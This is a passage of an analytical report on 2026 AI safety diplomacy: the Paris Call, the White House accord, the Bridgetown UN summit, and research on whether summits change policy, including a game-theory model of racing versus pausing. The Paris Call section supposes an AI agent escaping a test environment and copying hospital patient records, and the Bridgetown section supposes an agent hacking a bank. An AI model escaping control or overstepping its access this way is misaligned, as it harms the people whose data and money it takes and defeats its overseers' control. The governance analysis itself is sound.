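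World leaders gave their annual speeches to the General Assembly around the same time. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. If each leader spoke for one country, that is about 70% of UN member states.

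Gill's count is a rough measure of attention, because a leader who spent one sentence on faked videos counts as much as one who devoted a whole speech to loss of control. The comparison with 2017 is also little help in judging the effect of the summer's events, because ChatGPT came out in between. A figure for 2025 would be more useful. Gill was promoting a summit when he gave the numbers, but the rise from three leaders to 135 is too large to be explained by any reasonable change in the counting rules.

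### Agreements in Washington

On 25 September, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement a day later, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name suggests a focus on systems far beyond human ability, which is narrower than the Chinese name, since that could cover any kind of AI. But Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence", so the two governments may just have preferred different labels.

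Nobody can enforce the arrangement, which depends on each government telling its main rival about incidents it might prefer to hide. The incident channel was still not working shortly before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Four days after announcing the dialogue, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

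An external auditor could still be useful, depending on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may inspect and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and companies that want government contracts may listen to that person even if no law requires them to.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Norway and Finland started the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which was already circulating by the time of Macron's meeting. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill said that 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. That is nearly twice as many states as he counted for Macron's declaration. So more governments were willing to ask for control of frontier models than to join a framework that includes the companies, although the call had been open for longer.

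It is a political appeal and gives no one the power to control a model. Norway and Finland signed Macron's declaration too, and its signatories say they are building on the earlier call, among other efforts. The two initiatives therefore complement each other, but governments now have another text to sign, and no one has yet shown that the earlier one worked.

### The three commitments of the Paris Call

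Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and most by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, as well as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Altman, Amodei, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI represented the industry. Yoshua Bengio was among the researchers.

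The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories argue in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They agree that rules should be clear and predictable, that models need rigorous evaluation, and that transparency and incident reporting need immediate results. They then make three commitments:

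1. Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Evaluations will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
2. They will strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.
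3. Each party will take responsibility according to its role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, provide ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The common framework is supposed to use existing bodies, especially the international network of AI safety institutes. That could save years, because the institutes already test models and work together. A standard format would also make models easier to compare. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* contrasts such a format with the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own products.

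If a signatory's AI agent escaped from a test environment and began copying patient records from a hospital abroad, the developer should be able to shut it down under the third commitment. The developer should also raise the alarm under the second, but the signatories have yet to decide whether they need a new mechanism for doing so. The hospital's claim for damages would depend on liability rules that governments have promised to clarify. An engineer who foresaw the danger but could not persuade her managers would need a whistleblower channel that governments plan to open. The developer can do much of its part immediately, but many of the governments' promises require new laws or institutions.

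Also, a shutdown mechanism works only while the developer controls the model. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, another signatory, publish the weights of some of their models and cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.

The French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to an international response, but it had precedents in the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Park testing arrangement. The Paris Call is broader than the Bletchley Park arrangement, covering incidents and liability as well as tests.

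The Paris Call also goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside evaluation, which the Seoul text left optional. But it is weaker on risk limits than the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, because it contains no shared limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). A developer could let independent experts test a model, publish an alarming result in the standard format, and release the model anyway.

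### Who signed the Paris Call

The first six states to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Global News also lists Japan, but Stanciuc and BetaKit do not. Global News may have mistaken Japan for a signatory because its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting. Libnanews reports that she supported closer cooperation on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

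Britain, which started the summit series, was not among the first six either, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended and offered the expertise of the British AI Security Institute. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, did not sign.

Ten companies signed. The table compares them with the companies that had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier.

| Companies | White House accord | Paris Call, first signatories |
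|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Yes | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | Yes |

Google and Meta made voluntary promises to the US government but did not join this international declaration. They may have objected to particular terms, such as evaluation by independent experts, or preferred not to sign something their own government had declined. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so an American company could evidently join the declaration without giving up its agreement with the White House.

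The industry's support was narrower than the number ten suggests. Some of the signatories, such as Synthesia, which makes software for producing videos, do not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models. Of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's index in July, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral were among the first signatories, and none of the Chinese developers were.

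Support among states grew quickly. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, Gill counted 17 states and ten developers. On 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. In two weeks, the number of states had tripled, while the number of companies had risen by one. A state with no frontier developer gives up little by signing, but it may later apply the common standards when it buys or regulates AI.

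### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, and Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, both said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. Martin-Bariteau said that its contents were what was needed, but he expected them to fail without regulators to follow up on them, because voluntary promises had failed before.

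Several companies broke their Seoul commitments despite a deadline, which supports this criticism. The Élysée announced neither a timetable nor penalties for the Paris Call, according to Libnanews, so a company that has not opened its models to independent experts by next summer can say it is still preparing to. The public repository would help, because everyone could see an empty entry, but the signatories first have to build it.

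A binding text would have taken much longer to negotiate and might have had fewer signatures, or none from companies. The Paris Call could also prepare the way for law by settling technical questions, such as what counts as a serious incident. But this helps only if governments then pass the laws, and France's own record gives reason for doubt. Clubic reports that a French bill would require about 15,000 organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within 24 hours, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most critical ones. The rules come from an EU directive that France should have put into law by October 2024. In October 2026 the National Assembly took the bill off its agenda the day before the scheduled debate.

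The bill concerns cybersecurity in general, but it might cover AI developers because members of parliament added software publishers to it in committee. It would put into French law part of what Macron was asking companies and other governments to do voluntarily. That same month he devoted a meeting of his defence council to AI, which suggests he took the subject seriously. The bill's delay was in parliament, where he had less control.

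In his video message to Bridgetown, Macron suggested enforcing the Paris Call, which is voluntary, by requiring companies to agree to its principles before they can sell in a market. So far this is only one head of state's proposal. It is feasible, since the EU already attaches legal duties to selling AI in its market. But the companies most affected would include Google and Meta, and the US government already objects to European rules for technology firms.

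### Bridgetown

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the one-day Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November, with some participants attending online. Head Topics put expected attendance at about 150, while Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* put it at more than 250, based on UN information from before the summit. Participants were to include ministers from Norway and Finland, heads of AI safety institutes, company representatives and members of the UN's scientific panel. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts.

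Guterres and Mottley called on UN members to agree on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Guterres wanted it to include coordinated testing, minimum transparency standards, independent evaluation of frontier models, and information sharing between governments about serious incidents. No government signed a declaration, and the organisers had not planned to negotiate one.

Reports of the call differ on whether it included a deadline. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres asked governments to "begin discussions", while Mediafax, citing AFP, quotes him as asking them to develop the framework within the next year. That version includes no penalty for missing the deadline. Gill explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own systems to assess and manage AI risks, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. The systems could differ as long as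 their results were comparable.

Many countries have few or no incident response teams. Gill cited a World Bank report which found about 500 such teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income countries. A shared definition of a serious incident will not help a country that has no team to receive warnings.

Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and a member of the UN panel, said that models perform worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and may be less safe in them. A laboratory's tests in English therefore cannot show that a model is safe everywhere its customers use it. The day before the summit, the panel had published a paper on building countries' capacity, including their capacity to test models locally.

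Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for such work, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the hosts' call names no donors. A UN-supported network of 27 centres in five regions already provides more modest help.

Mottley made the most specific demands. When asked, she agreed that an AI laboratory should be liable if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also thought her government should buy a model only if it could cut the model off in an emergency. Like Macron's idea on market access, this would use customers' power over companies where there is no international law. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms alone, but a company might accept them from a large group of countries.

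Guterres warned of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and individuals. Voters may share this worry, but it differs from the risk of an agent escaping its developer's control, and tests for dangerous capabilities would do little about a concentration of economic power. The agenda excluded military AI, although Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons and warned that the ability to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies.

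The two November meetings also produced different accounts of how much governments already agreed. After the Paris meeting, Macron announced a "shared understanding of the situation", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Two weeks later, Guterres still listed a shared understanding of emerging risks among the things governments needed to build, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres's description fits the evidence better, because the participants in Paris may have agreed that the risks were real but did not publish a common estimate of how likely or severe they were.

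### The case against global rules

The Trump administration has accepted some international cooperation on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, agreed on an incident channel with China and sent Bessent to Macron's meeting. But it did not sign the Paris Call, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence after Bridgetown that Washington or Beijing would support the UN's proposed framework. Gill and his co-author Renata Dwan have said that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. That is true of the Paris Call but not of all such initiatives, since both countries signed at Bletchley Park.

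Vance had set out much of the American case against regulation in Paris in 2025. The following year, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported on the day he signed the White House accord. A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead without making anyone safer if other countries do not accept the same limits.

There is also a practical argument for acting at home. The US government can deal directly with most of the leading developers, whereas a UN framework would have to satisfy governments that have very different interests and, in many cases, no AI laboratory to supervise. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs only two governments to agree. If it works, it could do more to contain a dangerous incident than a declaration by countries that have no advanced models.

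The weakness of this position is that the harm may fall on people outside the United States. Customers in Barbados can lose money to an agent developed in California, but they cannot vote for the government that supervises the developer. The US government has less reason to protect them than to protect American companies. Mottley complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and a purely national system would not fix that. To address the objection to centralised rules, Guterres has proposed compatible national approaches instead of a single model. Governments could still disagree about who would carry out the "independent oversight" he wants.

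The industry is divided too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want to continue at full speed. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a model without an international agreement, but other companies might not do the same, especially if a competitor was about to release something better.

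Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that developers need to train larger models, so a slowdown could cost it sales. Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of the most capable models, and a slowdown might make it harder for others to catch up. These interests are a good reason to want evaluations by someone other than the companies, though they don't show which side is right.

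People who call for speed may also mean different things, such as faster development or faster adoption. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Bridgetown summit that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries. These views are compatible, because a hospital could start using a well-tested existing model sooner while developers took longer over the next one.

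European leaders want faster AI development and wider use. On 13 November, four days after the Paris Call, the 27 EU leaders met in Dublin for their first summit on AI. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of profound risks to humanity, and from Mensch, who urged them to invest more. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that António Costa, the president of the European Council, wanted to maximise the opportunities and control the risks. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, estimated that European technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion.

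Macron went further on 2 December, telling a meeting of European leaders and eight large companies in Paris that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Mistral AI and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, agreed to develop European computing capacity for frontier models. The French government is therefore trying to win a race whose risks it is asking others to manage. This doesn't break the Paris Call, whose signatories never promised to slow down.

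### The calendar for 2027

In 2027, the year of the Geneva summit, Britain will take over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, from the United States. Burnham wants to make AI central to the British presidency, to advance international standards and encourage uses such as treating cancer and dementia. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments missing from the Paris Call, but it works by consensus, so it is hard to adopt any text that either of them opposes.

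If governments keep to Guterres's timetable, the UN risk management framework will be ready by about November 2027. Negotiators could use the UN panel's comprehensive report, due the same year, as a shared account of the evidence. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, but he intends to advise his successor to pay particular attention to keeping AI under control.

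## Whether summits change policy or mainly signal attention

Political scientists have studied for decades how public worry and high-profile events affect policy, and their theories lead to different expectations about AI summits.

### Four theories and what they predict

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when three things that develop largely separately come together: problems that attract attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the national mood. He called this a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the proposals that succeed are usually ones somebody had ready. An AI summit could open a window by giving officials a deadline and an audience, and governments would then mostly adopt ideas that were already circulating.

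In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that American policy usually moved in the same direction as public opinion, particularly when the change in opinion was large and the issue was salient. The 14-point rise in concern about AI between 2022 and 2023 was large, but few voters consider AI a top issue. Their findings suggest that new rules become more likely as AI becomes more salient, with or without a summit.

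Christopher Wlezien added feedback from policy to opinion in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He treats the demand for more policy as a gap:

R = P* − P

Public demand for more regulation is the difference between the amount people want and the amount they have. Suppose people want AI regulation at level 7 on a ten-point scale and have level 3, so demand is 4. A law that raises the level to 5 reduces demand to 2, although people still want 7. A summit declaration leaves the level at 3, so demand should stay at 4.

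The view that AI summits mainly signal attention rests on a theory from Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He argued that governments often satisfy a large, unorganised public with gestures, while organised interests get the practical benefits. The gesture reassures people that someone is in charge, and their demand for action subsides. The theory suggests that a summit declaration may be enough to have this effect.

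Researchers could test Wlezien's prediction against Edelman's by asking the same people, before and after a summit that changed no law, whether they want more regulation. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI summit. Concern in Pew's surveys stayed flat through the later summits, so there is no sign that they calmed people, but Pew measured worry rather than demand for action.

### Four tests for crediting a summit

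A summit has a strong claim to have caused a policy if the evidence meets four tests:

1. Timing: the government adopted the policy after the summit.
2. Wording: the policy uses the summit's text or its distinctive ideas.
3. Attribution: the officials responsible cite the summit as a reason.
4. Novelty: the government was not already working on the policy.

The timing test is easy to pass, because most laws on frontier AI came after the Bletchley Park summit. Similar wording may come from a common source, and officials like to credit a meeting that their own leader hosted. Novelty is the most informative test, but it can be too strict. If Kingdon is right, a proposal may wait for years until an event gives someone a reason to adopt it. The summit may still have affected the speed or budget of a policy that fails only this test.

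### The British and American safety institutes

In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), Robert Trager, director of its Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, named the safety institutes among the concrete outcomes of the Bletchley Park summit. Another Oxford expert asked why governments were so reluctant to take any steps towards hard regulation when they already knew about present harms.

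The British institute grew out of the taskforce of early 2023, which Ritchie and colleagues say was modelled on the COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. The institute was therefore not a new policy, and strictly speaking it did not follow the summit either, because Sunak announced it a few days before the summit opened.

The summit probably still helped. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on both the summit and the institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. A government about to host the first summit on AI safety had a strong reason to want something of its own to show, which fits Kingdon's theory of how a policy window works. The institute changed public spending and gave officials their own test results, so it was more than a gesture. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body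 to go badly wrong, but that this one moved "as quickly as a tech startup".

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in the week of the summit. It required developers of systems more advanced than any at the time to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The White House had said in July 2023 that it was preparing an order, so the summit did not cause it. Vice President Harris announced the American institute in London that same week. The summit seems to have influenced the timing of that announcement and perhaps the institute's form, since two governments are unlikely to have created such similar bodies in one week by coincidence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

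### The EU code and the missing British bill

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Velasco and colleagues say the code built on the summit commitments, but the duty to manage systemic risk cannot have come from the commitments made in Seoul. The European Parliament added general-purpose AI to the draft act in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley Park summit. A later proposal added stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk, initially those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic computer calculations). The act passed with these duties in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit.

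The Seoul summit might have influenced the EU's 2025 code on how AI companies should meet their legal duties. The code calls for developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework, as companies had promised to do in Seoul. But three companies had frameworks before the summit, and the EU's drafters could have learned from those. The summit's contribution was more likely political, because a company that had publicly promised to write a framework could hardly tell the EU that writing one was unreasonable.

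Britain has the strongest claim to have led the summit series, but it has passed the least AI legislation. In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that "all jurisdictions will, in time" want mandatory rules for highly capable general-purpose systems, but it proposed none. Labour's election manifesto that year promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, but did not commit to a bill in that session. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

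Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing investment, particularly from the United States. Peter Kyle had demanded binding rules in opposition, but as the minister responsible he spoke of showing "a sense of humility" towards companies that spend more on innovation than the British state does. Because few voters treat the issue as a priority, the government risks little politically by delaying. Of the cases here, this one fits the signalling theory best. Public support was high, the governing party had made a promise, and the country had hosted the first summit, yet three years later companies had no new legal duty to make frontier models safe.

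### Laws in three American states

California began work on AI safety legislation before the first summit, when state senator Scott Wiener published the outline of a bill in September 2023. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a later bill in 2024 but signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, after the state's expert report on frontier AI policy. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies had promised at the Seoul summit, but Newsom credited the state's experts.

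New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it built on California's law.

Illinois has legislated on more immediate harms. It has regulated AI analysis of video job interviews since 2020, and it passed a law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment in 2024 and another restricting AI in psychotherapy in 2025. Employment and health are closer to what most people worry about than the subjects discussed at Bletchley Park, so these laws are compatible with Page and Shapiro's theory that policy follows opinion.

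| Policy | After a summit? | Uses summit ideas? | Officials cite a summit? | New at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK safety institute | No, announced days before | No | Yes, presented as a summit outcome | No |
| US safety institute | Same week | No | Partly, announced in London that week | Partly, followed from a planned order |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Partly, safety frameworks | Former summit organisers do | No, the act came first |
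| UK frontier AI bill | No bill | – | – | – |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Yes | Partly, safety frameworks | No, credit state experts | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Partly, safety frameworks | No, credit California | Yes |
| Illinois, employment and therapy laws | Yes | No | No known link | Partly, built on a 2020 law |

No policy passes all four tests. The summits most clearly affected when governments announced institutes and how widely safety frameworks spread. There is little evidence that they persuaded any legislature to act. But nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and seven cases are too few to rule out influence that left no written record.

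### Promises made at G7 and G20 summits

Older summits offer a longer record. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has assessed whether G7 members keep their promises every year since 1996. For the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, cover 20 of the 148 commitments. Each member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts them into a percentage:

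compliance = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100

One commitment was to keep investing in programmes that help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. Six members received +1, and the other two, Japan and the United States, received 0. The average is 0.75, which converts to 88%.

Overall compliance was 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 summit and 96% for 2023. These averages include partly kept promises, which score 50%. Members fully complied, scoring +1, in 106 of 160 cases, or 66%. The European Union had the highest average, at 95%, and Japan the lowest, at 65%.

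Leaders have made many more promises about technology. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts a record 70 in 2025, just over two-thirds of them on AI. *G7 France* puts average compliance with digital commitments at 74%, slightly below the 78% for all subjects. T20 Brasil gives an average of 71% for the G20, whose members are more varied.

A high compliance score does not show that the summit changed anything. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a promise to continue past behaviour as a commitment. At Kananaskis, for example, leaders said they were determined to improve border enforcement, and all eight members received full marks. The Trump administration had already been tightening the American border for five months and would have continued without the summit.

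The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals that meet agreed standards. The roadmap required members to produce something new together, so it is a better test of the summit's influence than border enforcement. One commitment is weak evidence, but it suggests that compliance is highest where governments were already doing what they promised.

The manual's defence of the scores is that leaders would hardly spend so much time negotiating commitments they did not intend to keep. Under Edelman's theory, leaders also have a reason to negotiate because the text itself reassures voters. Kirton and Cormier (2015) describe an early study of 209 G7 commitments, in which the average score was 0.31, or about 65%. Its conclusion was that commitments mattered, but not very much.

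*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* identifies more binding language and a separate meeting of the ministers responsible for the subject as measures with a plausible causal effect on compliance. The New Delhi declaration's language is not very binding, since most of its verbs are about as weak as "welcome" and "urge", which the Toronto manual does not count as commitments.

### Climate summits and public attention

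Summits might also affect policy indirectly, by changing public opinion. The best evidence comes from the United Nations' annual climate conferences, which get far more news coverage than AI summits.

Bakaki and Bernauer (2017), in *Do global climate summits influence public awareness and policy preferences*, ran an experiment around the 2014 climate conference in Lima. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and surveyed them before and after the conference. During it, they twice sent positive texts about the event to 398 participants and negative texts to 395, while 399 received nothing. Both kinds of text increased awareness of climate change, particularly among people who started with little, but neither significantly changed which policies people supported.

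The researchers assigned the texts at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the texts caused the rise in awareness. But they excluded people who failed questions about what they had read, so their sample was more attentive than ordinary news readers. Using positive and negative texts was realistic, since *Success or Failure?* (2024), a study of the 2021 conference in Glasgow, notes that journalists typically present climate summits either positively or negatively.

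A German study gives more support to Edelman. In *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public*, Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,121 people two weeks before, during and four weeks after the 2015 Paris climate conference, where governments adopted a global climate agreement.

| Share of respondents | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider climate change an important problem | 67% | 67% | 65% |
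| Know the conference's main objective | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Believe a global agreement is effective | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| Want Germany to play a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| Intend to act politically | 28% | 24% | 27% |

People learned a little about the conference and gained some faith in global agreements, but fewer wanted their own country to lead. Brüggemann and colleagues conclude that the conference calmed people more than it mobilised them. They suggest that citizens took the deal to mean no more effort was needed, although it depended on voluntary pledges that governments had yet to carry out.

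The effect was small. The study also had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events may explain part of the change. Germany was receiving very large numbers of refugees that autumn, for example, which could have made people less willing to take on another international responsibility.

The share of Germans who considered climate change important barely changed, but their demand for national leadership fell. An AI summit could similarly reduce demand for national leadership without changing Pew's figures on concern. To detect this, pollsters would have to ask people before and after the Geneva summit whether they want their own government to do more.

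### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares measured the effect of about an hour of argument, whereas someone who follows a summit on the news may hear about it for only a few minutes. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superintelligence. He gave a 13-minute talk, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. They then took questions.

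Audience members completed the same anonymous survey before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two.

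The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift because the median could only move from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

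Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade, but across the whole audience, estimates rose less among people who were already more familiar with the arguments.

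This audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the extinction statement, less than half the share who agreed in this audience before Soares spoke. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no control group, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Soares also has an interest in showing that his arguments persuade people.

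The study is a poor guide to how a summit affects the public, but it may be a better guide to how one affects the people who attend. Many ministers at an AI summit are new to the subject and spend hours with experts. If they respond as the Harvard newcomers did, a summit could change their view of the risks without affecting opinion polls. Velasco and colleagues say the early summits led certain countries to give AI governance a higher priority, possibly because ministers' views had changed in this way.

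### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to argue that joining a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if it considers uncontrolled superintelligence harmful enough. The argument addresses a concern that even a minister convinced of the risk may have, that slowing down would just let a rival win.

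In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. The result depends on five quantities:

- s is the safety level, the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.
- C is the cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries pay this cost, whoever loses control.
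- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser of the race gets nothing.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The smaller it is, the more reliably the stronger or faster country wins.
- Δ is the capability gap between the countries.

A country's expected payoff, with r as its rival's safety level, is:

payoff = P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

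The first half covers winning and the second half covers a rival winning, each with or without a catastrophe. Racing increases the chance of winning but also the chance of incurring C.

From this, Roussel and colleagues derive the condition for pausing when the rival pauses too:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(lose) − 1

Here s is the safety level when racing, B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much speed a country gains by racing, and P(lose) is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. A second, higher threshold applies to pausing even if the rival races:

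C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P(lose) − 1

If two countries are equally capable, P(lose) = 0.5. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. The first threshold is 1/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, and the second is about 8.86. The table shows one country's payoffs at three costs.

| Cost C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
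| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

If the penalty for racing is 1, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if they both paused. This is the usual argument against a moratorium. If the penalty is 10, each country does better by pausing whatever its rival does. If it is 3, each country wants to do the same as the other, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause.

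A summit could change the outcome in the middle case, where both governments can pause without sacrificing their own interests if each is confident that the other will. A declaration that requires nothing of its signatories would give little confidence, because a government planning to race could sign it too. Inspections or a shared system for reporting incidents would be more convincing.

Agreement is harder if one country is ahead. With a capability gap of 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the leader would join a mutual pause once the cost reaches about 0.4, but the country behind would join only once it reaches about 2.8. The country behind is more likely to lose if both are careful, so it has more to gain by taking risks.

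The model's weakest assumption is that a country that pauses can still win the race and build superintelligence with no risk of losing control. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.50 to each country, because one of them gets the whole prize safely. But under a real moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence while it lasted, and years of extra research might not make it perfectly safe afterwards. If a mutual pause were worth only 0.25 to each country, the lower threshold in the example would rise from 1.59 to about 3.6. The model therefore makes a moratorium look easier to sustain than it would be.

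Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government actions, including the Bletchley Park summit and the safety institutes. But governments do not necessarily share the public's worry, and a summit held mainly for show would not be evidence that leaders had changed their minds. Most of the evidence on governments also predates the Trump administration's turn against AI regulation. In the model, the cost is an objective fact known to both sides, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In practice, one government may fear catastrophe while its rival does not. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

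### Reforming the series or working outside it

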